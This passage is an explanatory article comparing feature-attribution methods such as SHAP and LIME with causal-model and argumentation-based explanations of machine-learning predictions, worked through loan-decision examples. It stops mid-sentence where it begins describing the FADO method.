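# Explaining machine-learning predictions with causal models and argumentation, compared with feature attribution

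## The basic ideas behind feature scores, causal models and argument graphs

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the part of AI research that tries to explain why an AI system produced a particular output. Much of the field deals with machine-learning models, which are programs that learn from past cases how to turn an input, such as a loan application, into an output, such as a decision or a risk score. The variables in the input, such as income, age and number of missed payments, are the model's features. A very common kind of explanation is feature attribution, which gives each feature a number, called an attribution score, for its share in one prediction. In a smaller body of research, the explanation is instead a graph of reasons for and against the prediction. This approach relies on two older tools: causal models, which describe what influences what, and formal argumentation,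 which describes which claims support or attack which.

Suppose a bank's model refuses a loan and the applicant asks why. The bank could reply with a feature score, "income: −0.3", or with a sentence, "your income was too low to offset the missed payments". Both can be correct about the same model, but they answer different questions. The score measures how much of the difference between the applicant's result and the average result is due to income. The sentence explains how income led to the refusal, which requires mentioning a second feature and how the two are related. It also implies something the applicant could use, that a higher income would have offset the missed payments.

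### What people ask of an explanation

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) reviewed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things to each other. Miller complained that most XAI researchers had relied on their own sense of what a good explanation is.

The most consequential finding is that explanations are contrastive. People usually ask why P happened rather than Q, where P is the fact and Q the "foil", and they often leave the foil unspoken. The refused applicant may mean "why refused rather than approved?", "why me, when my neighbour got the loan?", or "why this year, when you lent to me last year?" Low income is a good answer to the first question, but it doesn't answer the third if the applicant's income has not changed. An attribution score also has a foil, the average prediction over some reference population,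 but few applicants would guess it.

People also expect an explanation to give only one or two of the many causes. In Miller's example, a program that sorts pictures of arthropods can explain why it labelled a picture a beetle rather than a spider by pointing to the six legs. It doesn't need to mention the wings, eyes and stinger, although a full account of "beetle" would. Extra information can even do harm. Miller describes an experiment in which Tetlock and Boettger asked participants to predict the grades of a student, David, who studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. When the experimenters added irrelevant facts about David, the predictions moved toward the middle. This is some reason to distrust a bar chart with thirty features, although the participants were not looking at a model's output.

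An explanation is part of a conversation, and the explainer leaves out what the listener already knows. Slugoski and colleagues gave participants a police report about a school fight and asked them to explain to someone else why a person named George had assaulted another. Participants chose causes that they thought the listener had not yet heard about. Miller also draws a link to argument from this literature. "The water is hot because the central heating is on" is an explanation for somebody who already believes that the water is hot, and an argument for somebody who doubts it. A refused applicant at first needs an explanation, since nobody doubts the refusal, but may soon want to dispute whether the missed payments happened or whether they should count.

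All of this evidence is about people explaining things to people. Miller proposes that software should copy them, and only experiments with users can test that proposal. Two of Miller's remarks also count against causal and argumentative explanations as much as against scores. First, extracting a causal chain and displaying it is not yet an explanation, because a lay user may be unable to read it. Second, a justification shows that a decision is a good one but need not describe how the system reached it, so a persuasive case for refusing the loan could be unrelated to anything the model did. Miller even allows that a less likely but more convincing explanation may suit an explainer whose aim is trust, though it would serve the applicant badly.

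A reason here consists of a factor, the direction in which it pushes the outcome, and the step by which it affects the outcome. For example, low income (the factor) pushed toward refusal (the direction) because it left nothing to make up for the missed payments (the step). A score of −0.3 for low income gives the factor and, through its sign, the direction, but not the step. It also gives the size of the push, which the example sentence leaves out.

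### Shapley values, SHAP and LIME

The usual way to compute such a size comes from game theory. Several players earn a total together, and the Shapley value is a rule for sharing it among them. In feature attribution the players are the features. Let $N$ be the set of all features, and let $v(S)$ be the model's average output when only the features in the subset $S$ have known values. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is then

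$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The term in square brackets is the change in the average output when we reveal feature $i$ in addition to the features in $S$. The fraction in front is the share of all possible orderings in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$. The formula therefore gives the change in the prediction from revealing feature $i$, averaged over every order in which the features could be revealed one at a time.

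For example, a bank model uses two features, low income and missed payments. It outputs 0 (refuse) for applicants with both and 1 (approve) for everybody else. Half of all applicants have a low income, one in five has missed payments, and the two features are independent. The prediction to be explained is for an applicant with both.

| Known about the applicant | Average model output |
|---|---|
| nothing | 0.9 |
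| low income | 0.8 |
| missed payments | 0.5 |
| both | 0 |

The average output is 0.9 when neither feature is known, since one applicant in ten has both problems. If income comes first, it moves the average from 0.9 to 0.8, a change of −0.1. If it comes second, it moves the average from 0.5 to 0, a change of −0.5. The mean of these two changes is −0.3, which is the refused applicant's score for income. Missed payments change the average by −0.4 when they come first and by −0.8 when they come second, so their score is −0.6. The two scores add up to −0.9, the difference between the applicant's output of 0 and the average of 0.9.

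Missed payments get twice the score of low income, although both play the same role in the bank's rule, where each is necessary for a refusal and neither is enough on its own. The scores differ only because missed payments are rarer in the population. The difference makes sense for showing what sets this applicant apart from the others, but it is misleading if the applicant reads −0.6 as a sign that the model gives more weight to payment history.

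The scores also fit more than one model. Suppose a second bank computes a credit score as 1.35, minus 0.6 for a low income, minus 0.75 for missed payments. The average over the same applicants is again 0.9, and our applicant again gets 0. In a linear model with unrelated features, a feature's Shapley value is its weight times the difference between its value and its average, so the two scores are −0.6 × (1 − 0.5) = −0.3 and −0.75 × (1 − 0.2) = −0.6. These are exactly the first bank's scores, so nobody could tell from them which bank had refused the loan. Yet at the first bank a high income cancels missed payments completely, while at the second an applicant with a high income still loses 0.75 for them. The explanation "Your income was too low to offset the missed payments" is therefore true only of the first bank.

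*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), a method based on the Shapley value. SHAP starts from a base value, the model's average output, and divides the difference between it and the actual output among the features. Most models cannot run with inputs missing, so SHAP averages the model's output over values for those inputs drawn from the data. The exact calculation covers every subset of features, and the number of subsets doubles with each added feature, so a variant named Kernel SHAP estimates the result by fitting a weighted linear regression to a sample of subsets. Lundberg and Lee proved that, among explanations that add up one number per feature, only Shapley values meet three conditions: the numbers and the base value sum to the output, an absent feature gets zero, and a feature's number does not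 fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination. The theorem strongly supports Shapley values over other additive scores, but it does not support additive scores over other kinds of explanation, because it assumes the additive form.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which makes many altered copies of an input by removing parts of it at random. LIME runs the model on every copy and gives more weight to copies close to the original. It then fits a linear model with only a few features to the results, and the weights of that linear model are the explanation. In the paper's example of a flu diagnosis, sneezing and headache are evidence for flu, and the absence of fatigue is evidence against it. The paper also applies LIME to a classifier that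 sorted newsgroup messages into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy on unseen messages. The explanation showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The list of weighted words was enough to reveal the problem without a step-by-step account. LIME's weights describe a model badly if the model is strongly nonlinear even close to the input, because no linear model fits it there.

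Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME's explanations have the same additive form, and that LIME's regression returns the Shapley values if the altered copies are weighted in one particular way. LIME's original weighting is different, so the two methods can give different scores for the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, trace many such disagreements to choices that users rarely see, above all how a method defines a feature's absence. They conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions, and that a score can be interpreted only together with the assumptions behind it.

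### Structural causal models and interventions

The bank calculation treated income and missed payments as unrelated. In practice they are usually related, because people who are short of money are more likely to miss payments. A structural causal model can represent this relationship. It has exogenous variables, whose values come from outside the model, and endogenous variables, each with an equation that determines its value from its direct causes. Rago, Baroni and Toni (2022), in *Explaining Causal Models with Argumentation*, write such a model as a triple ⟨U, V, E⟩ of exogenous variables, endogenous variables and equations.

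Three variables are enough for the loan. Let L be 1 if the applicant has a low income, M be 1 if there are missed payments, and R be 1 if the bank refuses. L is exogenous, and the equations are

$$M = L, \qquad R = L \times M.$$

Under the first equation, everybody with a low income misses payments and nobody else does, which is crude but keeps the arithmetic short. The second equation is the first bank's rule. The model's graph has arrows from L to M, from L to R and from M to R. For the refused applicant, L = 1, so M = 1 and R = 1.

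An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value from outside. To work out the effects of the intervention do(M = 0), we replace the equation for M with M = 0 and solve the equations again. Suppose a relative pays the applicant's bills on time. Then M = 0 and R = 1 × 0 = 0, so the bank approves the loan. L is still 1, because the relative's help doesn't change the applicant's income.

If we observe that an applicant has no missed payments (M = 0), we can infer from the first equation that the applicant has a good income, but we can't infer this if we set M to 0 ourselves. This example shows most of the difference between statistics and causal reasoning. An observation allows inferences in both directions along an arrow, while an intervention affects variables only in the direction of the arrows.

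The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses a more everyday example, a gas grill. With the gas connected, the knob on high, the igniter pressed and the meat on, the flame is high and the meat comes out well done. If someone intervenes to set the flame to low regardless of the gas level, the meat comes out rare, but the gas level stays high.

Miller's contrasts fit this notation well. Miller's formal version, amended in *Modifications of the Miller definition of contrastive (counterfactual) explanations* (2023), defines a contrastive cause as a pair of values for the same variables, one from the fact and one from the foil. For the loan, the pair "M = 1, M = 0" accounts for "refused, approved". The definition of an explanation also refers to what the listener already knows, which keeps the conversational aspect of Miller's review.

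An arrow from M to R in the causal graph records only that M appears in the equation for R. The arrows would be the same if the bank refused everyone who had either problem, or if missed payments somehow made approval more likely. The equations show how the causes combine and in which direction each one pushes the outcome, but few users will want to read equations. Argumentation could add part of this information to the graph by labelling the arrows "for" and "against".

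### Argumentation frameworks

*On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (Dung, 1995) defines an argumentation framework as a set of arguments and a list of which argument attacks which. The framework leaves out everything else about the arguments, including their content. It is used to work out which arguments a reasonable person could accept together.

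Dung's opening example is a quarrel between two people, I and A, whose countries are at war.

- i₁: I argues that A's government blocks negotiations, because it does not recognise I's government.
- a: A replies that I's government does not recognise A's government either.
- i₂: I answers that A's government is a terrorist government.

The arguments i₁ and a attack each other because each is a claim that the other side is to blame. The argument i₂ is an excuse for the missing recognition, so it attacks a, and no argument attacks i₂.

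A set of arguments is conflict-free if no member attacks itself or another member. Here {i₁, i₂} is conflict-free and {i₁, a} is not. A set defends an argument if it attacks every attacker of that argument. A conflict-free set that defends all its members is admissible. The set {i₁} is admissible because i₁ attacks a, which attacks it. The set {a} is conflict-free but not admissible, because i₂ attacks a and a does not attack i₂. The admissible sets are the empty set, {i₁}, {i₂} and {i₁, i₂}.

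An extension is a set of arguments that can be accepted together under a stated rule, and Dung gave several rules. A preferred extension is an admissible set that is not contained in any larger admissible set. The quarrel has one, {i₁, i₂}, so I wins. The grounded extension is built more cautiously, by starting from the arguments that nothing attacks, adding whatever these defend, and repeating until nothing new is added. In the quarrel, the first round gives {i₂}, the second adds i₁ because i₂ attacks its attacker, and the third adds nothing. A stable extension is a conflict-free set that attacks every argument outside it, which {i₁, i₂} also does. A graph whose only argument attacks itself has no stable extension, and later authors introduced semi-stable extensions for such cases.

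The rules give the same result for the quarrel, but they can differ on other graphs. Dung's other example has two arguments that attack each other: Nixon is a pacifist because he is a Quaker, and Nixon is not a pacifist because he is a Republican. This graph has two preferred extensions, one for each answer, but its grounded extension is empty. Anyone using an extension as an explanation therefore has to choose a rule first, because the same graph can yield a firm answer, two rival answers or none, depending on the rule.

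Attacks alone are not enough to explain a prediction, since most people also want to know what supported it. Cayrol and Lagasquie-Schiex (2005), in *On the Acceptability of Arguments in Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks*, studied frameworks with two kinds of arrow, attack and support. Support is harder to define than attack. It has no single interpretation, as Cayrol and Lagasquie-Schiex later acknowledged, and researchers have proposed several specialised versions. If "the applicant missed payments" supports "refuse", this could mean that anyone who accepts the first claim must accept the second, or only that the second cannot be accepted without the first. The two readings lead to different extensions.

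Acceptance is also coarse, because it only sorts arguments into selected and not selected. Cayrol and Lagasquie-Schiex (2005), in *Graduality in Argumentation*, set out to sort them into more levels. A gradual semantics gives each argument a strength on a scale. One simple rule for attacks sets an argument's strength to 1 divided by (1 + the summed strengths of its attackers). In Dung's quarrel, i₂ has no attackers and gets 1. The strengths of i₁ and a depend on each other, and solving their two equations gives about 0.73 for i₁ and 0.37 for a. The order agrees with the preferred extension, but i₁ is now weaker than i₂ because a attacks it.

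In bipolar frameworks, arguments often have a starting strength. For example, "refuse the loan" might start at 0.5, supported by "the applicant missed payments" with strength 0.8 and attacked by "the applicant has had the same job for ten years" with strength 0.3. One common kind of rule takes the surplus of support over attack, 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, and moves the claim that fraction of the way from its starting strength to 1. Half of the way from 0.5 to 1 gives 0.75. The weak spot is the starting numbers, which are invented here but which somebody has to get from the model when using this kind of graph to explain a real one.

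At this point the graph looks rather like a set of attribution scores. Čyras, Rago and colleagues (2021) observe in *Argumentative XAI*, a survey of explanations built on argumentation, that attribution methods already connect inputs to outputs through weighted positive and negative relations. One could draw SHAP's output as a bipolar framework in which every arrow points straight at the prediction. An argument graph can show more than the scores when some of its arrows point elsewhere. For example, the two banks have identical attribution scores but different argument graphs. At the first bank, a high income counteracts the missed payments, so it is natural to draw "high income" as attacking the argument from missed payments to refusal. At the second, income and payment history affect the credit score separately, so both arrows go directly to the decision.

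That is an advantage only if the graph is right about the bank. Dung's definitions determine which arguments stand, given the attacks, but not where the arguments and attacks come from. Fidelity is how far an explanation matches what the model computes, and it varies among argument graphs as it does among scores. Čyras and colleagues distinguish two kinds of graph that researchers build for models that do not themselves reason by argument. A complete graph corresponds one to one with the model. Their example is a framework for PageRank, the algorithm that ranks web pages by the links between them. Pages and links become arguments, and an argument's strength is what PageRank computes. An approximate graph captures the model only in part, often to keep the explanation readable. For classifiers and probabilistic methods, the two categories closest to machine learning, they list one complete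 explanation, for PageRank, and three approximate ones. The other complete explanations concern planning, scheduling, decision making, knowledge bases and logic programs.

### Explaining the model and explaining the world

Suppose someone tells the applicant, "Your income fell, so you missed payments, so the bank refused you." The step from missed payments to refusal is about the bank's model, and anyone with access to the model can check it by running the program with other inputs. The step from lower income to missed payments is about the applicant's life, and the model contains nothing about that. In the three-variable example, R = L × M is the bank's rule, while M = L is a claim about borrowers that could be false without any change to the bank's program.

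Explaining what the model computes and explaining how the world produced an outcome are two different tasks, and the literature on SHAP ran into the difference early. The difficulty lies in $v(S)$, the average output when only some features have known values. There are two ways to average over the rest:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S] \qquad \text{or} \qquad v(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)].$$

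The observational version fills in the unknown features with values from people who resemble the applicant in the known ones. The interventional version sets the known features and draws the unknown ones without regard to them. The two versions agree when the features are independent. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the observational version but, to make it computable, offered an approximation that assumes independence, which is in effect the interventional version.

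Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argued that neither version is right in general. They trained a linear model on health survey data from 25,535 people to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. The interventional score for body mass index was zero, which is correct if the question is which features the model uses. The observational score was not zero, because body mass index correlates with features the model uses.

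Chen and colleagues recommend interventional Shapley values for explaining a refused loan. They used data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site, to train a model to predict default. They then ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and replaced up to ten of them, one after another, with the population average. The predicted risk of default fell much further when the features were ranked by interventional values. Observational values had attributed part of the prediction to features that the model hardly used, so changing those features had little effect. This is a fair test of fidelity, but it has limits as advice to borrowers because they cannot change features such as their age.

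The second case is in biology, where the particular model is not of interest. The experiment used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients, simulated a drug response as the summed activity of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise, and trained a sparse linear model, which ignores most features. When several genes are correlated, such a model may keep one and drop the others, including the one that affects the response. Observational scores divide the credit among the correlated genes, and ranking genes by these scores recovered more of the 40 true causes than ranking them by interventional scores.

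Chen and colleagues describe the two aims as being "true to the model" and "true to the data". *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still uses these phrases to compare the two kinds of SHAP value in a test for unequal treatment. Observational scores also give credit to a gene that merely correlates with a cause, even though altering that gene in a patient would do nothing. They can produce a better list of candidate genes for laboratory testing, but they cannot show which candidates are causes. More generally, Sarpong and Commey point out that most attribution methods compute associations relative to some reference distribution, and that these are causal effects only under assumptions that authors rarely state and that hold even more rarely.

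The "do" in the interventional version is an intervention on the model's input, so a SHAP score still isn't a claim about the world. Changing "low income" to "high income" on the application form leaves the missed payments on the form unchanged. If M = L is right, raising the applicant's actual income some years earlier would have prevented the missed payments too. At the first bank, either change gets the loan approved. At the second, changing the form raises the credit score from 0 to 0.6, while the earlier rise in income raises it to 1.35. An applicant who wants to contest the decision needs the 0.6 figure, and one who wants to understand what led to their situation needs the 1.35.

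The same ambiguity affects causal graphs and argument graphs. A graph read off a model's internal computation can look exactly like one that an algorithm infers from borrowers' records, with the same arrows between "income" and "missed payments". So the first question about any explanation method, whatever form its output takes, is whether it explains the model or the world the model makes predictions about.

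## SHAP scores on a two-variable chain, with and without a causal graph

The choice between explaining the model and explaining the world changes the scores even in a case with two variables and one arrow. Let $X_1$ be an applicant's income and $X_2$ the applicant's savings, both on scales that put the population average at zero. People with higher incomes save more:

$$X_2 = X_1 + \text{noise},$$

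where the noise has mean zero and does not depend on income. The bank's model ignores income and simply outputs the savings figure, $f(x_1, x_2) = x_2$. One applicant has an income of 1 and savings of 2. The model outputs 2, the average output is 0, and an attribution method has to divide the difference of 2 between the two features.

### Three answers to one question

Shapley values require the average output $v(S)$ for every set of known features. With nothing known it is 0. With savings known it is 2, whether or not we also know the income, because the model uses nothing else. That leaves $v(\{1\})$, the average output when we know only the income. Averaging over the two possible orders gives

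$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12\,[v(\{1\}) - 0] + \tfrac12\,[2 - 2] = \tfrac12\, v(\{1\}),$$

$$\phi_2 = \tfrac12\,[2 - 0] + \tfrac12\,[2 - v(\{1\})] = 2 - \tfrac12\, v(\{1\}).$$

So the scores depend on a single number: what savings should we assume for somebody with an income of 1?

As most people run it, SHAP fills in the missing savings with values from the whole population, regardless of income. These values average 0, so income scores 0 and savings score 2. The previous section called this the interventional version. Many papers call the results marginal Shapley values, which is a clearer name when real-world interventions are also being discussed.

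Conditional Shapley values (the observational version) fill in the savings of people who also have an income of 1, which average 1 by the equation above. Income now scores 0.5 and savings 1.5, although the model doesn't use income.

Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, proposed a third answer. They ask what the average output would be if somebody set the income to 1 in the real world and let the savings respond. On the chain, savings rise to 1 on average, so the causal Shapley values are again 0.5 and 1.5. Heskes and colleagues also split each score into two parts. The direct part is the change from giving the model the feature's value while the unknown features keep their old distribution. The indirect part is the change from the unknown features shifting in response. Income's score of 0.5 is entirely indirect, and savings' score of 1.5 is entirely direct.

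### Reversing the arrow

The conditional and causal scores are the same on this chain, but they differ if savings cause income instead, for example because savings earn interest. If income and the noise in the original chain both follow normal distributions with variance 1, the reversed model $X_1 = \tfrac12 X_2 + \text{noise}$, with a noise variance of ½ and a savings variance of 2, produces exactly the same joint distribution. People with an income of 1 still have savings of 1 on average, so the conditional scores stay at 0.5 and 1.5. But raising someone's income from outside no longer changes their savings, so the average output under do($X_1$ = 1) is 0 and the causal scores become 0 and 2.

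Heskes and colleagues derived general formulas for these two structures and two more, one in which a hidden common cause links the features and one in which each feature influences the other. Bucur tabulates the results in *A Causal Perspective on Shapley Values*. Our applicant's numbers give the following scores for income and savings.

| Shapley values | Income → savings | Savings → income | Hidden common cause | Mutual influence |
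|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0 and 2 | 0 and 2 | 0 and 2 | 0 and 2 |
| Conditional | 0.5 and 1.5 | 0.5 and 1.5 | 0.5 and 1.5 | 0.5 and 1.5 |
| Causal | 0.5 and 1.5 | 0 and 2 | 0 and 2 | 0.5 and 1.5 |
| Asymmetric | 1 and 1 | 0 and 2 | 0.5 and 1.5 | 0.5 and 1.5 |

The marginal and conditional rows are constant, so neither kind of score contains information about the direction of the arrow. The causal row varies only because someone specified that direction, so the causal scores are reliable only if the graph is correct. In the normally distributed case, no amount of data on income and savings could determine the direction.

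To limit the causal knowledge required, Heskes and colleagues offer a practical version that needs only a rough causal order of groups of features and, for each group, a decision on whether its members are related through a common cause or through mutual influence. Even this information is often uncertain. Bucur cites a study of COVID-19 and socioeconomic conditions in which researchers considered three plausible partial graphs, and later work that uses causal discovery to obtain the graph from data.

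### Should a feature that the model ignores get any credit?

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) argues that a feature the model ignores should get a score of 0 if the score is meant to explain the model. Its example has two binary features that are always equal and a model that outputs the first. When both features are 1, the conditional score of the second is 0.25, so a user can't conclude from a non-zero conditional score that the model depends on the feature. With marginal values, the second feature's score is 0.

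They argue that the confusion over which average to use comes from failing to distinguish observing a feature's value from setting it. They separate a person's true features from the algorithm's inputs. Intervening on one input leaves the others unchanged, however income and savings are related in the outside world, and so gives marginal values. Heskes and colleagues start from the same formula, $v(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)]$, but apply the intervention to the person's true features instead of the algorithm's inputs.

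Janzing and colleagues also computed marginal and conditional Shapley values for linear models, using simulated data and smartphone measurements of human activity. The marginal values had smaller errors, but error was measured against the feature's weight times its difference from the average, which is what a marginal Shapley value equals for a linear model. The experiments therefore add less than the paper's argument does. They show how far conditional values can differ from this standard, but not whether it is the right standard.

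Heskes and colleagues argue for causal values using bike rentals in Washington, D.C. They trained a model on the season, the weather and the general trend, then compared its predictions for two days in 2012 with almost the same temperature. October 10 was 13 degrees Celsius and December 3 was 13.27, and the model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals, respectively. Marginal values explained the two predictions in nearly the same way, mostly by temperature. But 13 degrees is cool for early October and mild for December. The causal values credited both season and temperature, and so explained the two days differently. Heskes and colleagues appeal to norm theory, a psychological account in which people explain an event by contrasting it with what would have been normal. They also object that marginal values assign no credit to root causes, such as genetic markers, whose effects all pass through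 other features. They leave the question of whether users prefer or understand the causal scores to future user studies.

We can check our applicant's scores against actual changes in the output. If we replace the income on the application form with the average, the output stays at 2, so the change is 0, which equals the marginal score. If the applicant had really earned an average income, and everything else that affected the savings had been the same, the savings would have been 1 and the output would have fallen by 1. The causal score of 0.5 matches neither change.

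Causal Shapley values can differ from causal effects because they must add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction, which is 2 here. Losing the above-average income would lower the prediction by 1, and losing the above-average savings would lower it by 2, for a total of 3. When savings come first in the ordering, income adds nothing further, so its Shapley value is the average of 1 and 0. A causal Shapley value is a share of credit that takes causal effects into account, and it should not be read as the effect itself.

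For somebody checking whether the bank's program uses income, Janzing and colleagues' answer of 0 is right, and 0.5 would be misleading. An applicant who wants to know what led to their result can learn from the 0.5 that income played a part, which the 0 does not show, but should not rely on the size of the score.

### Asymmetric Shapley values and Shapley Flow

Asymmetric Shapley values use causal knowledge to average only over the orders in which causes come before their effects, so on the original chain income always comes first. Income gets the full 1 by which it moves the average, and savings get the remaining 1. The income score now equals the real-world effect. Heskes and colleagues accept that this version may be preferable when the causes have a clear order in time, since people tend to assign credit or blame to the root cause. However, it loses the symmetry property of ordinary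 Shapley values, which gives equal scores to features that contribute equally. For example, suppose a model outputs 1 when exactly one of two binary features is 1, and all four combinations are equally common. When the output is 1, each feature scores 0.25. Adding an arrow with a causal strength of zero from the first feature to the second changes the asymmetric scores to 0 and 0.5. The original asymmetric values also condition on observations, so they credit income with 0.5 in the table when a hidden common cause is responsible.

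Shapley Flow puts the scores on the arrows of the causal graph instead of on the features. On our chain, the arrow from income to savings carries 1, and an arrow from the noise (everything else that affects savings) carries another 1. The amount that flows into savings equals the amount that flows out, so the arrow from savings to the output carries 2. The direct arrow from income to the output carries 0. These last two numbers are the marginal scores. At the other end of the graph, income and the noise each contribute 1, as in the asymmetric calculation. Much of the dispute about the unused feature is therefore about where in the graph to read the scores. But the user has to provide a causal graph with a rule for every feature, and has more numbers to look at. A graph of thirty features can have as many as 435 arrows.

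### What a score cannot tell about a change

The refused applicant may care less about how credit for the decision is divided among the features than about what would happen if a feature changed. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) that a large class of attribution scores can be useless for predicting the effect of such a change. Their result depends on specific conditions.

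Two of the conditions concern the attribution method, which must be complete and linear. It is complete if the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over a baseline distribution. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the score its own function would get on its own. SHAP with marginal values satisfies both conditions. So does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's slopes along a path from a baseline to the input.

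The next condition is that the user wants to know how the output behaves when one feature moves within some window around its present value, and that the baseline distribution gives some probability to nearby values outside that window. The last condition is that, for each behaviour under consideration, the possible models include every function that behaves this way inside the window and consists of two joined linear pieces outside it. Moderately large neural networks satisfy this last condition, but linear models do not, and most attribution methods work well for linear models.

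Now pick any two behaviours, for example "the output rises with this feature" and "the output falls". A user applies some rule to the score to decide between them. The theorem bounds how well any such rule can do in the worst case:

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

Sensitivity is the rate at which the rule detects the second behaviour when it is present, and specificity is the rate at which it correctly identifies the first. Someone who ignores the score and flips a coin gets 0.5 on both, which reaches the bound. Bilodeau and colleagues prove the bound by showing how to build a model with any chosen behaviour inside the window and any chosen score. They adjust the function outside the window until the average gives that score.

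The sign of a score can mislead, as in a model with one feature and the output $x^2 - x$. Let half of the population have $x = -1$ and the other half $x = 1$. The outputs are 2 and 0, the average is 1, and a person with $x = 1$ gets a score of −1. A small increase in $x$ from 1 raises the output, although a reader could take the negative score to mean that a higher value lowers it. A score of zero can also mislead. In the bank's savings model, an applicant with exactly average savings gets a marginal score of 0 for savings, although the model depends only on savings.

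Such cases also occur outside contrived models. Bilodeau and colleagues considered the functions $ax^n - x$ at $x = 1$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution and the average of $x^n$ between ½ and 1. For any complete and linear method, the probability that the score's sign differs from the slope's is between 25% and 50%.

They then tested trained networks, because one can infer little about typical networks from a worst-case theorem. They trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets of tables and images. For sampled test cases, they compared the scores with what the networks did when a single feature changed. One task was to tell whether raising or lowering the feature would increase the output, and the other was to tell whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance on both. Simple gradients, a smoothed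 version of them and LIME did better on the simple tables, but every method was near chance on images. They recommend deciding what one wants to know and then running the model repeatedly on altered inputs. For the applicant, that would mean running the bank's program with higher savings and checking the output.

The theorem as stated does not cover causal and conditional Shapley values. In the savings model, income's own function is zero, so a complete and linear method must give income a score of 0, but these methods give it 0.5. Being exempt from the theorem does not show that they predict changes any better. A causal score can differ from both the effect of changing the form and the effect of changing the income, as the applicant's 0.5 did.

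SHAP has both completeness and linearity, so *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) is wrong to describe the theorem as a proof that the two cannot coexist. The paper's own result concerns what happens when the bank retrains its model. It gives a computer-checked proof that when features are collinear, meaning that they carry much the same information, no ranking of them can meet three requirements at once: reflect the model, stay the same after retraining, and put every pair of features in order. With two interchangeable features, one training run may produce a model that relies mostly on the first, and another run a model that relies mostly on the second, so a ranking that reflects each model has to change between them. In the paper's survey of 77 public datasets, 68% had unstable rankings.

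Their remedy is to average SHAP scores over 25 or more retrained models and to report interchangeable features as tied. This is sensible for a researcher who wants to know which variables matter in a dataset, but it doesn't help the refused applicant much, because the refusal came from only one of those models.

### Scores for features that could not have mattered

Huang and Marques-Silva's *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) compares Shapley values with a logical notion of relevance. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set of feature values that guarantees the prediction whatever the other features are, and irrelevant otherwise. A set is minimal if no member can be dropped without losing the guarantee. The paper shows that, for some functions and inputs, an irrelevant feature has a non-zero Shapley value, an irrelevant feature outscores a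 relevant one, or a relevant feature scores exactly zero. The first and last of these failures can occur in the same prediction. The Shapley values are exact, so a better approximation would not remove the problem.

The first bank in the previous section refuses only applicants who have both a low income and missed payments. It therefore approves an applicant with a low income and a clean payment record, and would do so whatever the applicant's income. The average output is 0.9 if we know nothing about the applicant, 0.8 if we know only the low income, and 1 if we know the clean record. The score for low income is therefore ½(0.8 − 0.9) + ½(1 − 1) = −0.05, and the score for the clean record is 0.15. The applicant might well take the −0.05 to mean, wrongly, that a higher income would have made the approval safer.

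In this example the irrelevant feature has the smaller score, but *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) presents a decision tree with four features in which the only irrelevant one has the largest absolute score. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outscore relevant ones in Boolean functions with any number of variables. It proves only that such functions exist, and leaves the study of how common they are to future work. Kumar and colleagues had already argued in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) that fixing the mathematical problems of Shapley values introduces further complications, including the need for causal reasoning.

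### The reply that scores share credit

A defender of Shapley values can answer that they divide the credit for an existing difference, and that their derivation does not show what a change would do. Sarpong and Commey similarly distinguish attribution, which splits one prediction into contributions, from a causal effect, which is how the prediction would respond to an intervention. They regard confusing the two as a major source of misinterpretation. Janzing and colleagues similarly defended marginal values against the complaint that features with equal roles in a model can get unequal scores. They argued that if the aim is to explain a deviation from the average, the feature whose value is further from its own average should get more of the credit.

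The reply is a good answer to the objection that the scores are wrong. For the approved applicant, learning the low income first reduces the expected output from 0.9 to 0.8, and the score of −0.05 correctly reflects half of that reduction. Logical relevance is a different property, which Lundberg and Lee's conditions for Shapley values do not include.

The argument that SHAP scores only divide credit among the inputs is much less convincing as a defence of how people use the scores. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of clinical trials whose researchers took Shapley values close to zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on a measure of patient survival. That is a conclusion about what would happen if a trial dropped those criteria, and it needs separate evidence if the scores only divide credit.

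Beckers (2022) argues in *Causal Explanations and XAI* that feature attribution is appropriate for questions about a model's behaviour, as in an audit, but that advice on what to do requires a causal model of the world, because acting on one feature may change another. In Beckers's example, customers of a bank take out a safety deposit box once they have large savings. A model could learn from past cases that everybody with a deposit box gets a loan. The deposit box could then get a high score that accurately describes the model, but it would be absurd to advise an applicant to get one.

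### Estimating effects directly with FADO

If people want to know what a change would do, researchers can also try to estimate that directly. Flaxman, Carr and colleagues (2026), in *FADO*, define a feature's intervention effect as

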